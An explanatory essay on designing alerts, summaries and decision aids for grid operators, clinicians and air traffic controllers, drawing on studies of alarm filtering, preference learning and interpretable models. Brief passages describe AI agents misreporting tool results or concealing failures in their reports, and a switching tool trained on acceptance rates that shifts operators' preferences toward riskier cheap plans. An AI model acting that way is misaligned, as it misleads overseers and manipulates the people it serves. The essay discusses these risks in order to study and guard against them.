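An immediate alert prevents only the losses that would build up before the operator next looked anyway. If losses grow by an expected 0.5 units a minute and the operator will next check the line in ten minutes, the alert saves 5 units. If the operator will check in three minutes, it saves only 1.5, which doesn't justify even the less disruptive interruption. The same method can justify grouping alerts. Three minor notices worth 1.5 units each wouldn't justify three interruptions losing 2 units each, but if the operator can read all three together with a loss of 3, the combined alert has a net value of 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values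 may overestimate the benefit when messages concern the same thing, as grid alarms often do.

Their detailed work was on email, where one can often assume that losses grow steadily with delay. On a power grid, losses can jump suddenly. An overloaded line may carry the current safely for 20 minutes and then touch a tree. The general rule can represent such a jump, but only if somebody has estimated when it will happen. The probabilities can also be wrong. If extreme heat has raised the true chance of a second overload to 30 per cent and the model's estimate is still 10 per cent, the software will wait for the switching operation to finish when it should interrupt.

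### Showing the constraints of the whole process

This weakness is the starting point for ecological interface design, an approach developed for industrial control rooms. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, distinguish three kinds of event. Operators know familiar events from experience. Designers provide procedures or automatic controls for rare events they anticipated. Other events are new to everyone, and the operator has to improvise. After reviewing 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, Rasmussen's group concluded that the errors behind accidents arose when people met unfamiliar situations that designers had not, or could not have, anticipated.

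Designers usually choose a set of possible faults and work out what information the operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen object that this method can't, by definition, cover an unanticipated fault. The same objection applies to filters that suppress, group or rank alarms. Their rules are based on what designers considered important or on patterns in training data, so they are most likely to hide information the operator needs in events for which the operator has no procedure.

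They would instead show the constraints that govern a process when it is working properly. A fault that changes how the process works breaks at least one constraint, even if nobody anticipated the fault. For example, the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out, plus any losses and local use. Suppose a display shows 500 megawatts going in and only 460 accounted for, with normal losses of 2. The operator can see that some measurement or breaker position must be wrong, whether the cause is a frozen sensor or a connection missing from the records. Grid software already runs some of these checks automatically, so filters can use constraints too.

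To decide which constraints to display, designers describe the process at several levels. The following version for a power grid adapts the five levels that Vicente and Rasmussen give for industrial processes:

| Level | Example on a power grid |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply customers without exceeding safe limits |
| Underlying flows | Power in equals power out plus losses |
| General functions | Generation, transmission and protection |
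| Equipment | Which breakers are closed and what each line can carry |
| Appearance and location | Where the line runs and which trees are nearby |

Operators can move up the table to see why something matters and down to see how it works. For example, an operator who sees that the hospital might lose power can move down to find which breakers its supply depends on. The display should also demand no more effort than the task needs, so that a practised operator can respond to a familiar pattern at a glance but has enough information to reason through an unfamiliar one.

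In a related paper, Vicente and Rasmussen criticise displays that give every sensor its own indicator and leave people to combine the readings. The control room at Three Mile Island had this problem. It showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but operators had to combine the two to tell that the water was turning to steam. A filter could have reduced the 100 alarms to five without showing this. A display that plotted both readings against the boiling point would have shown it, although the alarms might still have distracted the operators from looking.

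A similar case occurred in aviation in 2010, when an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore and the debris damaged many other systems. The crew spent much of the next 90 minutes on a long series of alerts, some of which prompted them to repeat actions they had already taken. They eventually set the alerts aside and worked out which parts of the aircraft still functioned. Mosier and colleagues credit this change with allowing the crew to plan their successful landing. An ecological display would have shown the remaining functions first.

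The experimental evidence for these displays is favourable but limited. The literature review in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* found no earlier experiment that compared a display built on such levels with any other type. Burns and colleagues (2008) later ran a stronger test, reported in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, in which licensed operators used three sets of displays in a full nuclear plant simulator. The ecological displays improved situation awareness in events with no procedure to follow, mainly while operators were detecting the problem, but made no consistent difference in events that procedures covered. The theory predicts this pattern, although better awareness in a simulator doesn't show how many real accidents the displays would prevent.

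A process remains complex even when a display shows all of it. Vicente and Rasmussen stress that the designer, the machine or the operator has to deal with that complexity. A national grid has thousands of components, and a faulty sensor can distort every quantity that a display calculates from its readings. Vicente and Rasmussen also say their method doesn't address how a display should adapt to context, and that designers should ideally combine it with work on that problem.

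### Keeping the rest within reach

An interface can filter information without hiding any of it permanently. It can keep an overview always visible, with filtered detail beneath it and the complete data available on request. Shneiderman has recommended this order since the 1990s. On a power grid, the top layer could show the power balance in each area and the tasks that need a decision. The operator could open a task to see its alarms, and an alarm to see the raw measurements.

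Layers also have a weakness, because an operator has to suspect something before asking for details. Mosier and colleagues warn that decision aids which present only what someone considered "necessary" make it hard for pilots to judge whether the aid is right. A display can therefore show that some information is hidden. At Drax, shelved alarms stayed in the list in a different colour, and Sizewell kept demoted alarms as information. A grid display might add a count, such as "46 alarms held back", with a heading for each reason.

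The operator can't tell from a count alone which of the 46 suppressed alarms matters. Marking alarms that the filter has never suppressed before, or combinations that don't resemble past events, would help more. The operator could also switch off the filter for one area and see whether the situation looks different. These measures need testing, because every added marker takes up some of the attention that the filter was supposed to save. Designers face the same problem when they show people a model's internal workings.

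Some information should probably bypass the ranking. The power balance, any loss of supply to a hospital and any failure of the filter could have fixed positions on the screen. An operator could then notice a serious event even if the software had classified every related alarm as trivial.

### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have tested alert filters more thoroughly than grid companies have. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can usually override the warning. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors had overridden 52.6 per cent of 157,483 such alerts.

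Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Reviewers who checked a sample of overrides considered about 53 per cent of them appropriate. The share was 92 per cent for allergy alerts but only 12 per cent for advice about patients with kidney problems. A hospital that suppressed alerts simply because doctors often override them could therefore remove some useful ones. It would do better to check how often each type of alert was right.

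Another approach is to rank alerts by severity. Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals. One displayed all its interaction alerts alike, and its doctors accepted 34 per cent of the most severe. The other ranked them in three tiers, and its doctors accepted all of the most severe, but only because the software didn't let them proceed past a top-tier alert. Doctors at both hospitals could override moderately severe alerts, and they accepted 29 per cent of these at the hospital that ranked them and 10 per cent at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so ranking might not explain the whole gap.

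A randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, gives better evidence. They tailored alerts about drug combinations in nine Dutch intensive care units by turning off those that were of little use there, for instance because staff already monitored patients closely. The units made the change at different times, in random order. Among 9,887 patients, the tailored alerts reduced the rate of high-risk drug combinations by 12 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 18 per cent). So removing less useful alerts appears to have made the remaining ones more effective. The main outcome was the drugs that patients received, so the trial gives weaker evidence of how many injuries the change prevented.

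Making an alert harder to ignore can also do harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to receive or not receive an alert that almost blocked them from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians who received the alert responded as intended in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. In Horvitz's framework, the designers had given too little weight to the harm of interrupting for some patients.

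### A filter for mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial used software to set how many radiologists read each screening mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

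The new arrangement cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that it detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The false-positive rate was almost the same, at 1.5 per cent compared with 1.4 per cent under standard reading.

A screening system can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its standard for showing that the new arrangement wasn't meaningfully worse.

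This is unusually strong evidence for letting software direct attention, although several features made this filter safer than many others. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so a low score reduced scrutiny without eliminating it. The radiologists also saw the scores and, on suspicious scans, marks on the areas of concern, so the trial can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of this extra help. Because later diagnoses revealed what the readers had missed, the researchers could measure the filter's errors. A utility using the same design would send every alarm to at least one person and the riskiest to two, then check later faults against the alarms that only one person had reviewed.

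### Summaries written by language models

A filter selects from existing items, but a language model that summarises them writes new text, so it can add something false as well as leave something out. A patient's record might cover ten years and hundreds of notes, and a doctor with five minutes before an appointment may read little besides the summary.

In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured inventions and omissions in 450 notes that models wrote from transcripts of consultations. Clinicians found 191 inventions, affecting 1.47 per cent of the notes' 12,999 sentences, and 1,712 relevant omissions, covering 3.45 per cent of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences. On average, each note had almost four omissions. The clinicians rated 286 of the omissions as major, about two for every three notes.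 These totals include experiments with worse prompts as well as better ones, so a well-adjusted system could do better than the average.

Two other 2025 studies used older models from the GPT-4 family. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Encounter Summaries*, Williams and colleagues found that 47 per cent of GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information, 42 per cent contained invented content and 10 per cent contained inaccuracies. The other study, also by Williams and colleagues, compared 100 discharge summaries by a model with 100 by doctors. The model averaged 2.91 errors per summary and the doctors 1.82, yet reviewers rated the two sets about equally good overall. People who skim a fluent summary are unlikely to notice an extra error.

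*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system in everyday use at Stanford that lets staff ask questions about a patient's whole record. Summarising was the most common use, and the researchers estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. These numbers don't show whether models have improved since the earlier studies, because the records, tasks and definitions of an error were different.

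Many systems link each statement in a summary to the passage it came from. The links help a doctor spot invented statements but not omissions, since an allergy missing from the summary has no link. A hospital can reduce the risk of omissions by having ordinary software copy allergies, current drugs and recent test results from the record, so that the language model summarises only the rest. The grid operator's shift summary could likewise take its list of disconnected lines directly from the control system.

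Summaries of software agents' activity are harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's plans, reasoning and use of tools are spread across several components and may change or disappear before anyone reviews them. One component may drop important information before it reaches the next. An agent can also misreport what a tool returned, or write a report that conceals a failure. An engineer supervising a coding agent has to handle these problems as well as its requests for approval, and may want a short summary. At a minimum, a separate program should write that summary from the raw log, because the agent's own account could repeat its mistakes.

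Published omission rates for such summaries are scarce, but researchers have measured how well models find errors in agents' logs, and a good summary would have to report those errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande et al., 2025) contains 148 logs with 841 human-labelled errors. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent when it had to give both the location and the type of each error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) examines failures in systems of several agents. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the decisive step 14.2 per cent. Developers have replaced these models several times since, so current ones may do much better. Pinpointing the exact step is also harder than mentioning that something failed.

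A utility could measure omissions in its summaries by inserting known failures into copies of old logs and counting how many the summariser mentions. If the summariser mentioned 190 out of 200, the engineer would know that it misses about one in 20 failures of those kinds, but not how it handles other kinds. Some events are too important to leave to the summariser. A simple program could search the raw log for deleted files, changed permissions, failed tests and commands sent to live equipment, and list every one above the language model's summary.

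## How person and machine learn each other's priorities

Software that ranks alarms or recommends a plan relies on a judgement about what matters most. The utility could make that judgement itself and build it into the switching tool. Defenders of mutual learning think this is harder than it sounds, because operators make trade-offs they can't fully put into words.

Marot and colleagues note that even a simple overload with three possible remedies makes an operator weigh economic, practical and safety arguments, all of them uncertain. Some operators run many simulations before they act, while others rely on experience. Few could say how much money it is worth spending to cut the chance of a blackout by one in a thousand, although their decisions imply a figure every week.

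People can also be mistaken about their own preferences. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, gave 14 Swedish air traffic controllers a conflict to solve, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. The same conflict appeared four times, hidden among other scenarios. Seven controllers consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. When they were later asked in a questionnaire how they would prefer to solve it, none chose that solution, and four chose the reverse. Some may have mixed up the labels, but a tool built from their answers would have contradicted their practice.

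Preferences also change as people see the options. An operator may insist that the hospital must never depend on a single cable, then reconsider after learning that the only alternative is to cut off 4,000 homes.

### Learning from choices

A tool can estimate priorities from what the operator chooses. Suppose it offers two plans for the overloaded line and scores each for cost and risk, with lower scores being better. Plan A has a cost of 3 and a risk of 1, and plan B has a cost of 1 and a risk of 2. The tool gives each plan a utility, U, which is a single number for how attractive the plan should be to this operator:

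U = −(w_c × cost + w_r × risk)

The weights w_c and w_r represent how much the operator minds cost and risk. A logistic choice model then turns the two utilities into a probability that the operator will pick A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(U_B − U_A))

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it moves towards 0 or 100 per cent as the gap grows. The model therefore allows for people who sometimes choose the plan they usually like less.

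The tool starts with both weights at 1. This makes U_A equal to −4 and U_B equal to −3, so P(A) is 0.27. The operator nevertheless picks A. The tool responds with a gradient step, which shifts each weight in the direction that makes the observed choice more probable. Each weight changes by

step size × (1 − P(A)) × (B's score − A's score)

With a step size of 0.5, the weight on cost changes by 0.5 × 0.73 × (1 − 3) = −0.73, and the weight on risk by 0.5 × 0.73 × (2 − 1) = +0.37. The middle term makes surprising choices count for more. If the operator then picks A over B again, the tool takes another step:

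| | Weight on cost | Weight on risk | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| After one choice of A | 0.27 | 1.37 | 0.70 |
| After a second choice of A | −0.04 | 1.52 | 0.83 |

At the start, the tool gives a unit of risk the same weight as a unit of cost. After one choice, it gives risk about five times the weight of cost, which is a large change to base on a single choice. After two choices, the weight on cost is negative, so the tool would favour a more expensive plan even if it were no safer. Engineers can prevent this by forbidding negative weights, taking smaller steps and collecting more choices. With a step size of 0.1, the first choice would raise P(A) only to 0.35.

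The size of the weights also matters, because larger weights describe a more consistent person. Weights of (2, 2) represent the same trade-off as (1, 1), but they give a P(A) of 0.12 instead of 0.27. If an operator's choices vary from day to day for no apparent reason, the estimated weights will tend to be small.

The tool can learn only about factors in its formula. Perhaps the operator picked A because B would have left the hospital on a single cable. The tool would record this as a general dislike of risk and start recommending expensive plans for lines nowhere near the hospital. An engineer could add a term for the hospital, but only once somebody notices it is missing. Asking operators for a short reason when they overrule the tool would help.

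The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a larger version of this method. People compare pairs of short segments of a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict their preferences, and the system learns to behave in ways the model scores highly. The three processes run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour as the system changes.

### Comparing plans before settling on a preference

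Adding up weighted scores can't represent some preferences, however much data the system has. Suppose a third plan, C, has a cost of 2.2 and a risk of 1.6. It is cheaper than A and safer than B, and an operator might well like it as a compromise. But no positive weights make C the best of the three, because any weights that put C ahead of A also put B ahead of C.

Interactive multi-objective optimisation avoids this by keeping the objectives separate. The software discards any plan that another plan beats on one objective and at least equals on the rest. The remaining plans form the Pareto front, where improving one objective always worsens another. The operator looks at a few of these plans and asks for a different one, such as the cheapest with a risk below 1.7. The software returns plan C. The operator might then ask how much it would cost to bring the risk down to 1.3, decide that the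 reduction isn't worth the money, and keep plan C.

This suits people who find out what they want by looking at what is possible, because it doesn't require weights beforehand. But it requires their attention over several rounds, so it is better for planning tomorrow's switching than for responding to a line that may trip in ten minutes.

GridOptions, a tool already used by a grid company, does part of this. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and computes a set of plans for preventing overloads, rather than recommending a single best one. The plans make different trade-offs between objectives, including the security of the grid and the complexity of the plan itself, and the tool sets out the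 advantages and disadvantages of each. Operators can't yet enter their own plan and compare it with the others, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest adding this feature.

### A game in which the person teaches

In both methods so far, the operator only makes choices, and the software infers what it can from those choices. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) instead models the person and the machine as partners in a game. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function, a formula for scoring outcomes, that would make someone's observed behaviour sensible. In the cooperative version, only the person knows the reward function, but the machine's payoff is the person's reward. The machine therefore benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from helping it learn.

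They show that a person who behaves as if working alone is usually a poor partner in this game. An operator working alone picks the best plan and moves on. If that plan is both the cheapest and the safest, the machine learns nothing from the choice about how the operator would trade cost against risk. A better partner might spend fifteen minutes on old cases in which the cheapest plan was dangerous.

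The machine can also ask the operator about their priorities. Suppose a cheaper plan would save 4 units of cost but remove the hospital's second supply, and the tool estimates a 50 per cent chance that the operator minds this. If the operator minds, the loss counts as 10 units of harm. Choosing the cheaper plan without asking has an expected value of 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the tool would do better to keep the second supply, which has a value of 0. If it asks first, it can choose the cheaper plan only when the operator doesn't mind, for an expected value of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Asking is worthwhile if interrupting the operator does less than 2 units of harm.

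The researchers also showed that finding the best joint strategy can be reduced to a known kind of planning problem with a single decision-maker who has incomplete information. Such problems soon become too large to solve exactly, so they gave an approximate method. For a control room, though, the assumption that the person knows the reward function from the start is more doubtful than the approximation. The operator who reconsidered the hospital's second cable didn't know it, and neither did the controllers whose answers contradicted their own solutions. The model explains well why a person should teach the machine, but not what to do when that person is still working out their own priorities.

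### What the operator has to learn

The operator needs to know the machine's aims as well, a requirement that Billings included in his corollary on shared intent. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, whose framework comes from a European project called AI4REALNET, want operators to build up knowledge of four things: the grid, the AI's abilities and limits, their own strengths and weaknesses, and the way their decisions interact with those of colleagues. They propose four kinds of support, which might look like this in the control room:

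- **Transparency:** the tool shows that it ranks plans by how much energy they waste.
- **Exploration:** the operator enters a plan that removes the hospital's second cable and sees that its score doesn't change.
- **Animation:** the tool makes the operator think, for example with an alert when it recommends a type of action it has never recommended before.
- **Mirroring:** the display shows that this operator has rejected nine of the last ten plans involving a certain substation, while colleagues rejected three.

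Mirroring is the least familiar of these. The operator may distrust the substation for a good reason or because of one bad night there five years ago. The display can't show which, but it gives the operator a reason to consider the question.

Training cases can teach the same things before the tool goes live. A trainer might take 30 recorded overloads, have the operator predict the tool's recommendation for each, and then show the actual recommendation and what it would have led to. The set should include cases the tool gets wrong, such as one with a stale weather feed, because an operator who has seen only successes will have little idea where to expect a failure.

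Operators also need feedback once the tool is in use. Marot and colleagues report that the consequences of actions are poorly monitored in control rooms, and they suggest that an assistant could show how the grid developed after each action. They also warn about outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. A reckless plan may succeed because the wind picked up, so the assistant should also show the forecast available when the decision was made.

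Feedback explains what a system has just done. ExSitu's *Human-computer partnerships*, a research group's account of its aims, pairs feedback with feedforward, which shows what the system could do next in the current situation. For instance, before the operator enters a new risk limit, the screen could preview how it would change the ranking of plans.

Little of this exists in control rooms yet. Leyli-abadi and colleagues acknowledge that GridOptions mainly supports decisions and doesn't directly address learning. They add that methods for people and AI to learn together still need to be developed. The experimental evidence comes from other kinds of work.

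### Experiments on learning in both directions

Fusion is a system in which experts and a machine-learning model learn to classify text messages together. *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues, 2021) evaluates it in two case studies of online forums. The experts improved the model's classifications over time and also developed their own ideas of what belonged in each category. They didn't begin with finished definitions, as one would expect if preferences form during the work.

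Te'eni and colleagues (2023), in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, developed the system further on forums about drug trafficking and hacker attacks. In each learning cycle, the person and the model classify messages, exchange feedback and adjust how they represent the categories. The researchers then ran two experiments of eight cycles each and measured how much both the people and the model learned. Most experiments on AI advice measure only the quality of the joint decision, which can improve while the person learns nothing. Te'eni (2025), in *Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration*, concludes that because people and machines learn differently, present performance shouldn't be the only basis for deciding who does what. For this reason, a utility might leave some easy overloads to the operator even if the tool handles them slightly better.

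Classifying messages is an easier test than making switching decisions, because people can reread a message and argue about its label. A switching decision happens only once, and nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected plan.

Working together does not guarantee that people and machines learn from each other. *Do We Learn From Each Other* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments in which people and an AI of similar, moderate ability classified emotions. Both could learn from the collaboration, but the design of the AI's feedback and the order of work affected them unequally and could harm either one's learning, depending on how inclined the participants were to reflect before answering. A change that produces better training data for the switching tool could therefore leave some operators knowing less about it.

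### Advice that matches the controller's own strategy

Air traffic researchers have partly tested whether a machine that learns someone's priorities gives more useful advice. They gave controllers advice that resembled the controllers' own solutions, a match they call strategic conformance.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, reports an experiment that avoided having to build a machine that solves conflicts like a particular controller. Sixteen experienced controllers first solved conflicts by hand, without being told that the same ones came up several times. Later they received advice they believed was automated. Half of it replayed their own earlier solutions, and the rest came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

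| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0 per cent | 56.6 per cent |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Matching clearly raised acceptance, but since both kinds of advice were safe, the higher rate doesn't mean that the controllers made better decisions. They also accepted more advice in complex traffic (74.6 per cent) than in simple traffic (57.0 per cent). Westin interprets this as a possible sign that they evaluated the advice less fully under time pressure.

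The controllers rejected their own solutions in 64 of 256 cases. (An earlier summary, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives 61.) They may have disliked advice from any source, or been too inconsistent for an old solution to match what they now wanted.

The Swedish study with 14 controllers followed up these possibilities. The nine trainees accepted 77.8 per cent of matching advice and 66.7 per cent of the rest, but they received only 36 pieces of advice, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces, whether or not they matched. Two participants said that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. A tool that learned from their clicks would have wrongly recorded that they agreed.

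Across his experiments, Westin found that controllers were consistent about broad strategy, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but not about whether to turn it left or right or by how many degrees. A preference model for grid operators should probably focus on broad strategy too. It might learn that someone prefers rerouting power to reducing generation, without trying to predict which of two equivalent breakers they will open.

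### MAHALO

SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic control, later funded MAHALO, a project that finished in 2022. It studied whether automation should match the person, make itself understandable to them, or both. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom had usable data.

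Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they received three kinds of advice: personal advice modelled on their own solutions, group advice modelled on the participants' combined solutions, and optimised advice that ignored controllers' preferences. The simplest of three displays showed only the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the third also included a text explanation, which gave the intended distance between the aircraft.

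The results varied by site and scenario. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice. In one Italian scenario, they agreed most with optimised advice and changed its separation distance by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice that was meant to match them. Extra information had no overall effect, though the trend was negative.

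This may be partly because the personal models were only roughly tailored. There were too few examples to train a separate model for each controller, so the researchers built the models by hand from patterns in six solutions per scenario, and most controllers varied in what they did. MAHALO therefore tested whether people like roughly tailored advice, and leaves open whether a machine can learn one person's priorities from a realistic amount of data. The researchers conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which seems too strong for such mixed results. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official summary, says more cautiously that the effect had no uniform direction.

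The pattern was clearer for separation distance. When controllers saw more information, those whose usual margin was close to the optimised advice's target tended to respond as well or better, while those with a different margin tended to respond worse. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the typical change to the advice was zero in the group with similar margins and 2.57 nautical miles in the other. These comparisons involve groups of seven or nine people and were picked out from many tests, so they are better treated as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible because the display showed the target behind the advice, so controllers who wanted something else could see the disagreement and act on it. Lower acceptance may then mean that the person has learned the machine's priorities.

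### The case for fixed, public priorities

A utility could decide that none of this learning should affect the tool's priorities. Its board and the regulator would agree how much cost to accept for a given reduction in risk, publish the figures, and keep them the same for every shift until the next formal review.

A tool that learns from people's choices picks up their bad habits, such as approving carelessly when tired, as well as their good judgement. Measuring the tool by how often people agree with it won't reveal the problem. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,408 people chose which items to pack within a weight limit, with advice from a model. Some submitted worse solutions than the model had recommended, although they could easily have compared the two, and paying for performance didn't help. A model that learned from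 such answers would copy the mistakes, and its measured accuracy could be misleading.

Learned priorities may also differ between people. If the day shift's tool protects the hospital's second cable more strongly than the night shift's tool does, the hospital's safety depends on the time of day. Handovers also become harder, because the incoming operator has to understand why the previous one left the grid as it is. Westin, Borst and Hilburn make this point about their own idea in air traffic control. Westin suggests that it may be better to limit individual differences in some workplaces, such as the flight deck.

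Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most alignment methods assume an unchanging reward function, although people's preferences change and AI systems can influence them. They extend the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions so that the person's reward function can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the system does. In this model, several common training methods resemble objectives that reward a system for changing what people want, or for preventing their preferences from changing.

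This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the vendor trains the switching tool to maximise acceptances over a year. If it shows a balanced mix of plans, operators accept 70 per cent. If it shows only cheap plans, they accept 50 per cent in the first month, then get used to them and accept 90 per cent for the remaining 11. The yearly average is about 87 per cent, so training favours the cheap plans, and the operators end the year caring less about risk. A tool trained only to get its next plan accepted would show the balanced mix, although its advice could still shift people's habits by accident. MAHALO's summary describes a mild form of this risk. The system's advice always involved turning one aircraft, which may have steered controllers away from turning both slightly.

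Westin, Borst and Hilburn propose influencing the controller deliberately. A new system would start by giving advice that closely matches the controller's own solutions, then gradually move towards better ones once the controller trusted it. This might work as training, but the controller would trust the advice because it matched their own solutions, which is no evidence that it is right. Westin also cautions that personalised systems can affect trust independently of how well they perform. A utility that tried this should at least tell its operators.

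### Learning within published limits

Defenders of learning can reply that a fixed formula also contains the habits of whoever wrote it. The tool that ignored the hospital used a fixed formula. Keeping the weights unchanged for ten years would also preserve priorities set when the grid had far less wind and solar power.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017 to handle this. The machine treats the formula it was given as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind, not as a complete statement of their aims. If engineers wrote the cost formula for ordinary weather, the tool would become less certain of it during a heatwave and could act more cautiously or ask for instructions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this reduced the undesirable behaviour caused by badly specified rewards in experiments.

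A utility can fix some priorities and let the tool learn others. The MAHALO researchers suggest an advisory system that optimises overall but lets each controller adjust certain settings, starting with the separation margin. On the grid, the hospital's second supply could be a hard limit that stays the same however often operators reject the tool's advice. The tool could then learn how much a unit of risk is worth, but only between one and three units of cost. Plan A is the better choice whenever a unit of risk is worth more than two units of cost, so operators could still lead the tool to prefer it. If a single click pushed the estimate to five, the tool would cap it at three and send the change to an engineer for review.

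The operator should be able to see and change the learned weights. A weight of 1.37 won't mean much to someone who can't state their own trade-offs, so the screen could show consequences, for example that with these weights the tool would have recommended the safer plan in 14 of last month's 20 overloads. This works for a formula with a few weights, but if the vendor predicts preferences with a neural network, the utility company would have to test the network on standard cases instead.

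Periodic reviews could use the same cases to compare shifts. To detect the tool's influence, some of the comparisons should come from outside the tool, because a tool that shows only cheap plans also limits the evidence about what operators prefer. Twice a year, the utility could ask every operator, including those who haven't used the tool yet, to choose between plans in randomly selected pairs. If only the tool's users have started to accept more risk, the tool has probably influenced them.

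Even then, someone would have to decide whether the change was for the better. Operators who accept more risk may have grown careless, or they may have learned from the tool that their old margins were needlessly wide. Carroll and colleagues examined eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be very useful. The utility's reviewers would therefore need evidence about the grid itself, such as how hot the lines actually ran under plans that operators used to reject.

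## Do inspectable models lose accuracy?

Rudin expects readable models to lose little or no accuracy on tables of meaningful measurements. Defenders of opaque models expect a loss when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. Both sides think readable models have more difficulty with photographs, language and long sequences of actions.

### Early comparisons on tables

In the early 2000s, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of far more complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). Additive models later closed much of the remaining gap. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared models on ten data sets from fields such as healthcare and finance, and found that the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model,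 performed about as well as the best opaque model tested. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which the pneumonia project also used.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This means that additive models aren't always less accurate, but one could still do worse on a particular dataset.

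*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a review of 143 papers covering 430 data sets, found no significant average difference in performance between the two kinds of model. However, neural networks were a fairly weak standard of comparison on tabular data for many years, and the review cites studies in which they performed worse than methods based on decision trees.

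### The TabArena leaderboard

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard, sets a higher standard. It kept only 51 of the 1,053 data sets it examined, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. It tested most models with their default settings and up to 200 random alternatives, and the EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search for their model. Several of the organisers had developed other models on the leaderboard, but not the EBM's closest rivals, CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost. Like the EBM, these three add up many small decision trees, but each of their trees can combine several inputs, so nobody can draw the result as one graph per input.

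The EBM almost matched its rivals on some tables and fell far behind on others. The figures below are for tuned models, except that the last column takes the best result from any other single model:

| Prediction | Measure | EBM | Best of the three rivals | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home loan | AUC (higher is better) | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on a credit card | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
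| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | AUC | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Health insurance expenses | Typical error (lower is better) | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,508 |
| Noise from a wing section | Typical error | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| A measurement of protein structure | Typical error | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

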